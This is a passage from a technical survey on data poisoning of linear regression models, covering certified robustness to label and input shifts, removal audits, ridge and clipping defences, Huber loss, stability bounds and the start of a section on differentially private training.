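*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) solves this problem for a slightly more general budget, in which each response has its own interval of allowed changes. The interval may be lopsided or allow no change. The paper focuses mainly on biased or mistaken labels, such as salaries that reflect a gender pay gap, but the method applies regardless of why a response is wrong. An example's largest upward push on the prediction is its weight times the top of its interval if the weight is positive, or times the bottom if it is negative. Adding the k largest upward pushes to the clean prediction gives the highest reachable prediction,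 and adding the k largest downward pushes gives the lowest. If both lie within a chosen tolerance of the clean prediction, the test point is certified. Otherwise, the selected changes are a successful attack. Adding pushes one at a time until the prediction falls outside the tolerance gives the smallest k for which an attack succeeds.

The paper prints the ridge matrix as XᵀX − λI, but it should be XᵀX + λI.

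They tested the method mostly on classification, fitting least squares to two-valued labels and assigning each test point a class according to whether its prediction was above or below a cutoff. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), a follow-up, added a dataset of mortgage applications. The table gives the share of test points whose predicted class cannot be changed by any choice of a given number of label flips.

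| Labels the attacker may flip | Digits 1 and 7 | COMPAS (reoffending) | Mortgage approval | Income over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 91.1% |
| 0.25% | 96.3% | 91.8% | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| 1% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 61.3% | 50.7% |
| 2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 23.3% |
| 5% | 13.1% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The income model had 26,153 training examples, so about 260 well-chosen flips are enough to change the decision for any one of roughly half the people in the test set. Each of these targeted attacks would need a different set of flips, so no single attack changes half the predictions at once.

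The regression task was to predict exact income, with each prediction allowed to move by up to $2,000. When each changed response could move by at most $1,000, 97.1% of test points were still certified even with 10% of the training set changed. With shifts of up to $10,000, 69.6% were certified when 1% of the training set changed, and none were when 3% changed. Because the change in a prediction is linear in the shifts, only the ratio of the shift limit to the tolerance matters, so a $1,000 limit with a $2,000 tolerance gives the same result as a $10 limit with a $20 tolerance.

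Which examples an attacker can change matters as much as how many. In the 2023 experiments, no income prediction survived when the attacker could flip any 12% of the labels. More than 95% survived when the attacker could flip only Black people's labels, and only from low income to high. However, fewer than 2% of the people in the data were Black, so this restriction also reduced k.

The exact method has to sort again for every test point. Meyer and colleagues also give a faster version that bounds each coefficient separately by the same top-k sum and then combines the intervals. It certified 10,000 income predictions in 31 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for the exact method. Its bounds are looser because the k examples that push one coefficient furthest may not be the ones that push another furthest, yet the combined intervals allow both changes at once. In some cases, with 2% of labels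 open to change, the exact method certified 80% of test points and the faster one certified none.

Test error has no such shortcut when there are several coefficients, because the attacker maximises a quadratic function of the shifts. The best k examples for moving the coefficients in one direction may be poor for moving them in another.

The effect of poisoning is also much easier to analyze when the victim's algorithm is known. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers a victim who might use any linear classifier that fits the poisoned labels perfectly. It proves that deciding whether fewer than a given number of label flips can put a target in the wrong class is NP-complete, by a reduction from the vertex cover problem. For a fixed least-squares fit, the analogous question can be answered by sorting. The paper instead computes lower and upper limits on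 the number of flips needed, using 15 datasets. It gets the lower limit by splitting the data into pieces, solving each piece exactly and adding up the answers.

### How damage grows with k when inputs can move

With one input variable and no intercept, there is still an exact method. The poisoned slope is at most m exactly when

Σ xᵢ′(yᵢ′ − mxᵢ′) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all n examples, shifted or not. This is a plain sum, so the best shift for one example does not depend on the others. For a candidate m, compute how far each example could reduce the sum, add the k largest reductions, and check whether the total gets to zero. Then bisect on m.

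When the input and the response can each shift by at most 2, the worst ten-example attack on the running data moves ten disagreeing examples from (1, −1) to (3, −3), or from (−1, 1) to (−3, 3). The slope falls to 420/1,080, or 0.389. This drop is more than five times the largest that ten response shifts of 2 can cause.

How quickly the damage grows depends on whether the inputs have a limit. Suppose every input, before and after the attack, has length at most B, and every response is at most b in size. Each residual is then at most R = b + B‖θ̂‖. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of G. Replacing k examples can reduce it by at most kB², so the exact formula gives

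‖θ̃ − θ̂‖ ≤ 2kRB / (μ − kB²).

While kB² is small compared with μ, the bound grows in proportion to k. In the running data, with B = b = 1 and k = 10, the bound is 0.030 and the true worst case is 0.020. Once kB² reaches μ, the bound is useless, because the attacker might be able to overwrite everything the data contained about some direction.

Now let the inputs go free and keep |y| ≤ b. Write H for Σx² over the n − k untouched examples and s for the slope fitted to them. If the poisoned points sit at (aᵢ, bᵢ), the new slope is (sH + Σaᵢbᵢ) / (H + Σaᵢ²). For a given Σaᵢ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes Σaᵢbᵢ largest in size when all the |aᵢ| are equal and every response is at its limit. So the best attack stacks all k points in one place (or at its mirror image through the origin). Optimising over that place gives a lowest slope of

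½ [s − √(s² + kb²/H)],

and the highest slope has a plus sign in the middle. When b is large, these are close to ∓(b/2)√(k/H). The points then sit at inputs of about ±√(H/k) and between them have half the total weight in the fit. Adding more points lets the attacker move each of them closer in, which makes the line through them steeper, but only as the square root of k.

The table shows the lowest slope an attacker can reach by replacing k examples in the running data, under four limits on the replacements.

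| k | Inputs and responses within ±1 | Inputs within ±1, responses within ±100 | Inputs free, responses within ±1 | Inputs free, responses within ±100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.399 | −0.0005 | −1.35 |
| 10 | 0.480 | −0.510 | −0.005 | −4.78 |
| 100 | 0.300 | −9.60 | −0.056 | −16.4 |

When inputs are limited to ±1, a hundred shifted examples do a hundred times as much damage as one. When inputs are unbounded and responses can be large, a hundred do nine times as much damage as one. Unbounded inputs still allow more damage for every number of shifted examples k, because the first one does so much. When inputs are unbounded but responses are limited to ±1, the next 99 examples add little to the damage done by the first.

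For any number of input variables, a similar limit holds on average predictions. Let θ₀ be the OLS fit to the untouched examples. However far out the attacker places k points with responses at most b in size, the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of θ₀ and of the poisoned fit, taken over the untouched inputs, is at most

P + (b/2)√(k/(n − k)),

where P is the root-mean-square size of θ₀'s own predictions. The half appears because the poisoned inputs, measured relative to the untouched ones, enter the fit through factors of the form σ/(1 + σ²), which never exceed ½. For k = 10 and b = 100 in the running data, the limit is 5.52 and the worst attack achieves 5.28. This is a certificate that needs no limit on the inputs at all, but it is rarely a comforting one, since P alone allows the attacker to wipe out the model.

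### Finding the worst set is hard in general

The bisection method works because one number, m, describes the whole fit. With d coefficients, the same idea requires searching a grid of candidate vectors that grows exponentially with d. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that some of this growth in running time is unavoidable. They studied the problem of finding the fewest deletions that change a coefficient's sign, in a version that also allows examples to be partially down-weighted. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) explains that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, their result means any algorithm that always gets the answer right must, in the worst case, take time n raised to a power proportional to d. Shifts can reproduce deletions once U and V are large enough, so it would be surprising if the problem were easier for input shifts.

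Although the deletion problem is hard in the worst case, Freund and Hopkins solve it exactly, in nearly linear time, when the regression has a single yes-or-no treatment variable, and also for difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in two groups.

Another special case concerns learned indexes, database structures that use regression to predict a key's position in a sorted list. The input is the key and the response is its rank, so inserting one key also raises the rank of every larger key. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, prove that the best single poison key always sits next to a legitimate one. The greedy attack, which repeats the best single insertion, is not always optimal for several keys, although earlier work had assumed it was. For the keys 2,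 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it inserts 12 and then 10, but inserting 37 and 38 together does more damage. The greedy attack still came close to optimal over 3,000 test cases, where their proved upper bound on any attack's damage was on average 3% above the greedy attack's damage and never more than 25% above it.

### Attacks on real regression data

Most early poisoning research attacked classifiers. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. It covered OLS, ridge, LASSO (which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients) and a mixture of ridge and LASSO. The attacker can only add points, and all inputs and responses, including the poisoned ones, must lie between 0 and 1. The study used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on peer-to-peer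 loans, and house prices. Poisoned points made up 4% to 20% of the training set.

The attack copies real examples, moves their responses to the opposite end of the range, and then improves the points by gradient ascent on the model's error. Moving the responses together with the inputs helped a lot, as it does for a single example. The most effective points ended up near the corners of the allowed range, so an attack that takes much less computation did nearly as well in several cases. It draws random points with the data's mean and covariance and rounds them to the corners.

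In the worst case, poisoning raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times its clean value, and for ridge on the house data to 60 times. These ratios are large partly because the clean error was small. In the running data the clean error is 0.75, and an attacker who replaces 10% of the examples within ±1 raises it only to 0.79. Similarly, a linear model fitted the loan data badly even without poisoning, and the attacks increased its error by a smaller factor. The absolute damage could also be severe. With 12% of the training set poisoned, one attack on LASSO for house prices gave a mean squared error of 0.369, while always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.25. On the warfarin data, with 20% poisoned, the median patient's predicted dose changed by 139% under LASSO and 151% under ridge. The ridge penalty was evidently not much of a defence at these poisoning rates.

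Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the smallest residuals and drops the rest. Against their own attacks it kept the error within 1% of its value without poisoning, but it requires knowing how many examples are poisoned. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that extends the attacks to regression on nonlinear features and to attackers who can alter only responses. It also finds that attacks designed to be inconspicuous can get past the existing defences for regression, some of which then perform worse than no defence.

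### Audits that remove examples

Economists ask a similar question when a study's conclusion rests on the sign of one coefficient, such as the effect of a loan programme on profits. They ask how few observations would have to be removed to flip that sign. In 2020 Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced a fast way to look for such a set. It gives each observation an influence score and adds up the k largest scores to predict how the coefficient would change if those k observations were removed together. In a microcredit study of more than 16,500 households, they found 15 whose removal reversed the sign of the result and made it statistically significant.

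Adding scores fails under masking. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added a cluster of ten points far to the right, which changed the fitted slope to 0.52. Removing the ten restores a slope of −0.99. The additive method selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary points and predicted that removing them would not change the slope's sign, which refitting confirmed. Adding up exact single-deletion effects failed in the same way. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential point and refits, found exactly the ten cluster points. It was the only method that passed all their tests, although they could build artificial datasets on which it failed.

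Finding a small set with these searches proves that the conclusion is fragile, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust. Freund and Hopkins found published papers that had missed this distinction. A study of incarceration after the end of Jim Crow reported that changing its result would require removing at least 19% of its data, but Freund and Hopkins found a set of under 6% that was enough. A study of whether dictatorships exaggerate economic growth reported a minimum of 5%, and they found a set of about 3%.

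Proving that no small set exists takes a different method. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, split the effect of a removal into a first-order part, which is a sum of influence scores and therefore easy to maximise, and a remainder due to the change in G, which they bound for all sets of size k at once. Their bounds are valid for any dataset, without assumptions on where it came from. These are four of the 14 regressions they audited:

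| Regression | Observations | Smallest set found that flips the sign | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights and dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Mexican cash transfers, non-poor households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Mexican cash transfers, poor households, first period | 10,781 | 224 | 119 |
| Oregon health insurance, days in good health | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

The true number is known only for the second row. In each of the others, it lies in a range whose upper end is two to four times its lower end.

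### How many removals least squares can take

These audits might suggest that OLS is fragile by nature. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, show that it is not, provided that the data are well behaved. They assume independent examples from one distribution with light tails, and inputs that are not close to collinear. A linear model need not be correct. Then, with high probability, the largest change in the coefficients that any k removals can cause is at most a constant times

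(k/n) log(en/k) + (1/n) √(kd log(en/k)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. This goes to zero whenever k is a vanishing share of n, even if the number of coefficients d is itself a fixed (small enough) share of n.

They also show that the effect of removing k examples is negligible next to ordinary sampling error if k is much smaller than √(nd)/log n. With 10,000 examples and 100 coefficients, that means removing well under 109 examples, which is about 1% of the data. The guarantee no longer applies if k is a fixed share of n. In that case, they prove for a standard linear model with Gaussian inputs that the worst change does not go to zero as n grows.

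The logarithm comes from the few largest products of residual and input in a random sample. The running data have no such extremes. Removing ten examples can lower the slope by 0.005 or raise it by 0.015.

Extreme responses and dependent observations help explain why the audits found such small sets. Azar and colleagues examined the responses in the cash transfer data, which are household consumption in pesos. In each of the six regressions, the greedy search had removed at least one household whose consumption was between 13 and 33 standard deviations above the mean. In the night lights data, the removed observations came from only a few countries and years, so they were far from independent. Refitting with the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large residuals, raised the number of removals needed from 21 to 124 in one regression and from 224 to 570 in another.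 In the regression that five households could overturn, five were still enough, but the original estimate had not been statistically significant.

None of this protects against an attacker who shifts examples, because the theorem requires every remaining example to be an honest draw. Removing an honest example can only take away influence it already had, whereas a shift can create influence by moving an ordinary example to a place where no honest one would be. To make the slope negative in the running data, an attacker must delete 501 examples, change the responses of 251 by at most 2 each, or shift the inputs and responses of 63 by at most 2 each. If the inputs can be shifted without limit, one example is enough.

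A removal bound still covers the removal half of a replacement attack. It limits how far θ₀, the fit to the untouched examples, can be from the clean fit. The earlier bound on free inputs limits the effect of the k bad examples that the attacker then adds.

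## Limiting influence with a ridge penalty and bounded data

One example whose input has no size limit can reverse the OLS slope in the running data. Two defences that take little computation are a ridge penalty and clipping, which forces every input and response inside fixed limits before the fit. They address different weaknesses, and a bound on one example's influence that holds for every dataset needs both.

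### What the penalty changes

Let G₋ be the matrix that the other n − 1 examples contribute, with λI included. If the attacker puts the remaining example at input x′, each unit of its response moves the coefficients by

(G₋ + x′x′ᵀ)⁻¹x′ = G₋⁻¹x′ / (1 + x′ᵀG₋⁻¹x′).

Write s² for x′ᵀG₋⁻¹x′. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction at a test input z then moves by at most √(zᵀG₋⁻¹z) · s/(1 + s²). The last factor never exceeds ½, so one unit of response moves the prediction at z by at most

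½√(zᵀG₋⁻¹z),

and some choice of x′ achieves this. With one input variable, the largest change in slope per unit of response is 1/(2√(Σx² + λ)), where the sum runs over the other examples.

The table illustrates this with the running data. The fifth column repeats the calculation for a direction in which the other examples have Σx² = 1. In the last two columns, the attacker replaces one example with another that can have any input and a response within ±100.

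| λ | Clean slope | Clean test error | Slope change per unit of response | The same where Σx² = 1 | Lowest slope after the attack | Test error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.0158 | 0.500 | −1.35 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.752 | 0.0151 | 0.050 | −1.30 | 3.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.813 | 0.0112 | 0.016 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.957 | 0.0048 | 0.005 | −0.45 | 1.66 |

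A penalty of λ = 100 has almost no effect where the data are plentiful. Halving the attacker's effect there takes a λ of about 3,000, which also shrinks the clean slope to 0.125. Even at λ = 10,000, the poisoned model does worse than one that always predicts 0, whose test error is 1. No λ limits the damage, because the change in the fit stays proportional to the poisoned response. With λ = 1,000 instead of no penalty, an attacker needs a response about 1.4 times as large to cause the same change.

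In the sparse direction, the same penalty of 100 reduces the attacker's effect tenfold. This matters most for targeted attacks. Suppose the model has a second input variable, uncorrelated with the first, that is zero for most examples and has Σx² = 1 in total. An error of 0.5 in its coefficient adds only 0.00025 to the average test error, but it moves the prediction by 0.5 at an input where that variable equals 1. Koh and Liang's attacks on images pushed in directions like this one. However, ridge also multiplies the coefficient that honest data would give in that direction by 1/101, so the model effectively stops using the variable.

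### Clipping and the sensitivity bound

Clipping scales any input longer than a limit B down to length B and truncates any response outside ±b. With B = b = 1, clipping changes the poisoned example from (−30, 100) to (−1, 1), so the OLS slope falls to 0.498 instead of −1.32. The clean data in the running example do not change, because they already lie within the limits.

On some datasets, clipping without a ridge penalty still lets one example change the slope greatly. Suppose 999 examples have input 0 and the last has input 0.001 and response 1. The OLS slope is 1,000, and flipping the sign of that response makes it −1,000. With λ = 100, the same flip changes the slope from 0.00001 to −0.00001.

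With both defences, the global sensitivity is finite. (This is the largest change in the coefficients from replacing one example, over all allowed datasets.) Start from the exact formula for one replaced example,

θ̃ − θ̂ = G′⁻¹(r′x′ − rx).

Every eigenvalue of G′ is at least λ, so multiplying by G′⁻¹ shrinks a vector by a factor of λ or more. Each residual is at most b + B‖θ̂‖ in size and each input at most B in length. Therefore

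‖θ̃ − θ̂‖ ≤ 2B(b + B‖θ̂‖)/λ.

This still contains ‖θ̂‖, which depends on the data. Ridge multiplies the part of y along each singular direction of X by σ/(σ² + λ), where σ is the singular value, and this factor never exceeds 1/(2√λ). Since ‖y‖ ≤ b√n,

‖θ̂‖ ≤ b√n/(2√λ).

Bousquet and Elisseeff get a limit twice as large by comparing the penalised objective at its minimum with its value at zero.

For n = 1,000, λ = 100 and B = b = 1, the limit on ‖θ̂‖ is 1.58 and the sensitivity bound is 0.052. In the running data, the worst replacement changes the slope by 2/1,100, or 0.0018, which is 28 times smaller than the bound. If the other 999 inputs are all 0, replacing (1, 1) with (1, −1) changes the slope by 2/101, or 0.020, and no dataset with one input variable allows an appreciably larger change. The bound therefore overstates the worst case for one input variable by a factor of about 2.6. The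 remaining factor of 11 arises because the running data have Σx² = 1,000, while the global bound must also hold for datasets with a much smaller Σx².

An owner who wants a certificate for one particular dataset can use the earlier bound for k replacements, 2kRB/(μ − kB²), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of G and R = b + B‖θ̂‖ is the residual limit. At λ = 100 this bound is 0.0026 for one replacement and 0.027 for ten, against true worst cases of 0.0018 and 0.018. Multiplying the global bound by ten gives 0.52, which is more than the slope itself. The owner can compute μ and θ̂ from the data in hand, even if k of its examples are poisoned, because the clean data are then k replacements away. Private training, which scales its noise to the sensitivity, generally has to use the global bound.

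The limits B and b should come from outside the dataset. If the owner sets b to the largest response in the training set, the attacker controls b. Limits that are too tight also distort the clean fit. Truncating the responses in the running example at ±0.5 halves the slope to 0.25, which increases test error as much as a penalty of 1,000 does. Clipping the inputs at ±0.5 instead doubles the slope to 1, and test error rises from 0.75 to 1 unless the owner clips fresh inputs the same way before predicting.

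### Ridge's uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff give a constant for ridge as an example of their theory. For responses between 0 and b and inputs no longer than B, removing one example changes the squared error at any test point by at most

2B²b²/λ,

after converting their penalty to the convention used here. Replacement doubles it. At λ = 100 and B = b = 1, this gives 0.02 for removal and 0.04 for replacement.

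This constant is too small in general. It assumes that the squared error has slope at most 2b with respect to the prediction, which is true if every prediction lies between 0 and b, but a ridge model's predictions can fall outside that range. With 999 training examples at (0.316, 1), one at (1, 0), and λ = 100, removing the example at (1, 0) raises the model's slope from 1.572 to 1.580. The squared error at the test point (−1, 1) then rises by about 0.04, twice the bound this constant gives.

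Their general theorem is sound, and it gives a correct constant once the slope of the loss accounts for the size of the predictions. That slope is at most 2(b + BM), where M = b√n/(2√λ) is the limit on ‖θ̂‖. For replacement, the uniform stability of ridge is then

γ = 4B²(b + BM)²/λ.

Multiplying the sensitivity bound by B and by the slope of the loss gives the same formula. With B = b = 1 and n = 1,000, γ is 0.27 at λ = 100 and 0.009 at λ = 1,000. γ falls faster than 1/λ because M also shrinks. If λ grows in proportion to n, M stays fixed and γ falls as 1/n.

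Replacing k examples one at a time changes the loss at any point by at most kγ, so test error rises by at most kγ. For ten replacements at λ = 1,000, this guarantees a test error of at most 0.8125 + 0.09, or about 0.90, on the running data. The worst attack reaches 0.818. At λ = 100, the bound on the rise is 2.7, which is too large to be useful.

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, prove a similar sensitivity bound for any penalised fit whose objective is strongly convex and whose loss has a slope of at most ρ. They point out that squared error meets the slope condition only if the coefficients are bounded as well as the data. For ridge, their general bound is twice the direct one above, so the direct formula is the better choice.

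In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study how stable training remains when some of the data are already poisoned. In their setting, n machines train a model together, f of them hold poisoned data, and the server combines the gradients with a rule that discards outliers. They measure stability by changing one honest example while leaving the poison in place. For convex losses, the poisoning worsens uniform stability by an amount of order f/(n − f), which is nearly proportional to f when f is small. Their result limits the gap between training error and test error on honest data, but not how far the poison moved the model.

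### The worst-case fit that ridge solves

People also call ridge robust for a reason that has nothing to do with replaced examples. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, considered data that are uncertain throughout but within known bounds, and chose the coefficients with the smallest worst-case training error. When only the inputs are uncertain, the problem is

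min over θ of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖.

Here Δ can change every entry of X, and ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ, which is the greatest length Δv can have when v is a vector of length 1.

The textbook chapter *Robust approximation* has a short derivation. Let e = y − Xθ. By the triangle inequality,

‖e − Δθ‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + ρ‖θ‖.

The matrix Δ = −ρ(e/‖e‖)(θ/‖θ‖)ᵀ has size ρ and stretches e along its own direction by exactly ρ‖θ‖, so the inequality is tight. The worst-case problem is therefore to minimise ‖y − Xθ‖ + ρ‖θ‖. Setting the gradient to zero gives

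Xᵀe = (ρ‖e‖/‖θ‖)θ,

which is the ridge equation with λ = ρ‖e‖/‖θ‖. Every ridge fit with nonzero coefficients and nonzero residuals is thus the best worst-case fit for some ρ. El Ghaoui and Lebret present this as a principled way to set the penalty, since an engineer may know how accurate the measurements are.

On the running data, λ = 100 corresponds to ρ = 1.66. However someone alters the inputs within that budget, the slope of 0.455 has a mean squared error of at most 0.794 on the altered training data.

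The guarantee covers a fixed slope, but the owner refits after the poisoning, so the guarantee does not bound the change in predictions. Lengthening the inputs of the 250 disagreeing examples from 1 to 1.105 uses the full budget of 1.66 and lowers the refitted ridge slope from 0.455 to 0.410. The old slope has a training error below 0.794 on the altered inputs, but the owner predicts with the refitted slope.

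The budget also poorly suits poisoning, where an attacker can change a few inputs by a large amount. It allows changes averaging 0.05 across all 1,000 inputs but excludes a shift of 2 in a single input. A larger ρ would allow bigger shifts, but once ρ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖, which is 15.8 here, the best worst-case fit is a slope of zero. Covering a move of one input from 1 to −30 requires ρ to be at least 31, so the resulting fit ignores the data.

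Narang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning for Linear Models*, compare the training errors in the two problems. The poisoned training error cannot exceed the worst-case one, so the ridge argument bounds how badly the model fits the poisoned data. But training error is a poor measure of damage, because an attack can badly distort the slope and leave a model that fits its poisoned data quite well. In their experiments, with 100 synthetic examples and 10 input variables, the coefficients from the two problems differed. On the original data, the worst-case fit stayed close to the best fit for shifts of up to 0.8, while the model trained on poisoned data did badly even for small shifts.

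Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) show in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* that a worst-case fit equals a penalised fit if the norm used to measure the perturbation Δ suits the loss. Otherwise the penalised problem gives only upper and lower bounds on the worst-case problem, and the two may share no solution for any choice of λ and ρ.

Random errors in the inputs also lead to ridge regression. If each input has independent noise with mean zero and variance τ², the expected sum of squared errors equals the ordinary sum plus nτ²‖θ‖². For the running data, λ = 100 corresponds to a noise variance of 0.1. When nobody is attacking, worst-case fitting usually does worse than averaging over random noise in this way. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) describes the average results of worst-case fitting as usually unsatisfactory.

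### Choosing λ when the data may be poisoned

Every positive λ adds bias to the clean fit, so ridge helps only if it limits the damage from poisoning enough to make up for that bias. In the running data with replacements inside ±1, it does not. Ten replacements can raise the test error to 0.7504 under OLS and to 0.7540 under ridge with λ = 100. Ridge slightly reduces the shift the attacker can cause, but its clean slope is already further from the best slope, and the attacker pushes in the same direction as the penalty.

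Without clipping, how much a ridge penalty helps depends on the direction of the attack. Moving one example from (1, 1) to (30, 100) raises the OLS slope to 1.84, and a penalty of 5,099 brings it back to exactly 0.5. Moving the example to (−30, 100) instead makes the slope −1.32, which a ridge penalty can shrink toward zero but cannot make positive.

The owner usually needs a validation set to find the value 5,099, and an attacker who poisons that set can influence the choice of λ. Suppose the 1,000 training examples are clean and the owner picks λ using another 100 examples in the same proportions. The attacker changes ten of these from agreeing to disagreeing. The best slope on the validation set falls to 0.3, so the owner picks λ = 667, and test error rises from 0.75 to 0.79. That increase is a hundred times the one from changing ten training examples in the same way. If the owner does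 not clip the validation set, one example at (−10, 10) is enough to push λ as high as the search allows and the slope to nearly zero. The attacker cannot do more damage than this, because a penalty on clean training data can only shrink the slope.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) notes that poisoned examples can end up in every cross-validation split, because cross-validation reuses the training data for validation. The paper instead chooses the penalty λ using a small trusted validation set, and tests this on logistic regression and neural networks with image data. The defender picks λ to minimise the loss on the trusted set, and the attacker picks the poisoned points to maximise the same loss. A λ fixed in advance did badly, since too high a value reduced accuracy when there was no attack and too low a value left the model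 vulnerable to poisoning. When λ was chosen using the trusted set, the model stayed accurate with and without poisoning, and the chosen λ grew with the number of poisoned points. Earlier attacks assumed a constant λ, which made these classifiers look less robust than they can be.

This is good evidence that a few trusted examples are useful, but it is weaker than a certificate because the attacks come from gradient methods that may stop at a local optimum, so a stronger attack might exist. The models are also classifiers, whose loss grows more slowly on bad examples than squared error does.

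The bounds above also assume a fixed λ, so they can fail when λ is chosen from the data. Replacing one example can then change λ and move the coefficients by more than the sensitivity bound allows. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem for privacy. One of their solutions is to choose λ from the theory, without looking at the data. For strong privacy, this gave more accurate models than private tuning did.

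### Losses that limit the residual

The Huber loss is r² for residuals of size up to a threshold c and 2c|r| − c² beyond it. An example with a huge residual pulls on the line no harder than one with a residual of c. With c = 2, the clean data in the running example still give a slope of 0.5, because no residual exceeds 1.5. The table shows some of the earlier attacks on an example at (1, 1) and one new attack, all without a penalty or clipping.

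| Example moves to | OLS slope | Huber slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −99) | 0.400 | 0.497 |
| (−30, 1) | 0.247 | 0.439 |
| (−30, 100) | −1.32 | 0.439 |
| (−1000, 1) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| (1000, −10000) | −9.99 | −10.00 |

Huber's loss works very well against extreme responses but fails against extreme inputs. An example's pull on the slope is proportional to its input times its residual, with the residual capped at c. The other 999 examples have inputs of size 1, so together they can pull no harder than the one example with an input of 1,000. The line therefore passes almost exactly through that example, leaving a residual too small for the cap to help.

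According to Bertsimas and Copenhaver, statisticians found long ago that minimising absolute errors, or using Huber's broader family of M-estimators, does poorly when the inputs contain gross errors. To address this, they later developed generalised M-estimators (GM-estimators), which also give less weight to examples with extreme inputs.

Clipping the inputs has a similar effect and is simpler. If the inputs are clipped to length at most B and the model is fitted using the Huber loss with threshold c and a ridge penalty, the argument behind Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem shows that replacing one example changes the coefficients by at most 2Bc/λ. With B = 1, c = 1 and λ = 100, this bound is 0.02, compared with 0.052 for squared error. It requires no limit on the responses and does not grow with n. Bousquet and Elisseeff's own example uses the loss from support vector regression, which ignores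 small errors and then grows with slope 1. Its stability constant, B²/(2λ), also does not depend on the size of the responses. For data with a few very large but genuine responses, such as household spending, clipping the inputs and using the Huber loss with a ridge penalty is probably better than truncating the responses and fitting by least squares.

### More coefficients than examples

If a model has more coefficients than training examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest one, the minimum-norm fit,

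θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

assuming that no input is a combination of the others. Ridge approaches it as λ falls to zero, as Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) point out in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*.

A minimum-norm fit reproduces every training response exactly, including the poisoned ones, so if an attacker shifts a response, the prediction at that example's input shifts by the same amount. The coefficients can move much further. With inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0), raising the second response by 1 raises the second coefficient by 100, because the inputs differ only by 0.01 in the second variable. With a ridge penalty λ, shifting the responses by a vector v moves the coefficients by at most ‖v‖/(2√λ), so λ = 0.01 caps the change at 5 for a shift of 1.

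In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove that the minimum-norm fit is also the best worst-case fit when each input may move by up to some small radius, and they give the exact threshold for that radius. The worst-case fit looks especially misleading here, because a model can be optimal against altered inputs and still reproduce every poisoned response.

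A model that fits poisoned examples exactly can still predict well on other inputs. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, assume that the responses follow a true linear model plus arbitrary errors. An attacker may choose the errors after seeing all the inputs, but the inputs themselves must be honest random draws. If the inputs are Gaussian and the norm being minimised suits a true model that is sparse or otherwise simple, the typical prediction error on a fresh input is of the order of the average noise level, ‖ξ‖/√n, where ξ is the vector of errors. The number of coefficients must exceed n by at least a logarithmic factor. The result extends to penalised fits if λ is small enough.

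An attacker who shifts k responses by at most V adds at most V√(k/n) to the noise level. With ten shifts of 2 among 1,000 examples, that is 0.2. The bound also includes the full level of noise not caused by the attacker, whereas ordinary regression averages that noise out as n grows, so this theorem's guarantee is weaker than the usual ones when nobody attacks. For the Euclidean norm, the bound also contains the length of the true coefficient vector, because the minimum-norm fit shrinks towards zero and can miss much of a real effect.

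The theorem gives a rate, but its constants are too large for a useful certificate. Its dependence on the noise level is the best possible. Chinot and colleagues prove that if the errors may have any average size up to some level, then for every estimator there is a case in which, with probability at least 3/8, its squared prediction error is at least a sixteenth of that level squared.

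## Training a linear model with differential privacy

Ridge regression on clipped data limits how far one example can move the coefficients, but it always returns the same answer for the same data, so it is not differentially private. Private training adds random noise. The methods differ mainly in whether they add it to the finished coefficients, to the objective, to XᵀX and Xᵀy, or to each step of gradient descent. On the running data, at the same ε, the best placement adds less than a hundredth as much error as the worst.

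Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use λ = 100 and data limits B = b = 1. With these values, the ridge slope is 0.455 and its test error is 0.752 before noise is added.

### Output perturbation

This is the simplest method. The owner chooses B, b, λ and ε, and then:

1. clips every input to length B and every response to ±b;
2. computes the ridge coefficients θ̂;
3. draws a noise vector N with density proportional to exp(−ε‖N‖/Δ), where Δ is the global sensitivity;
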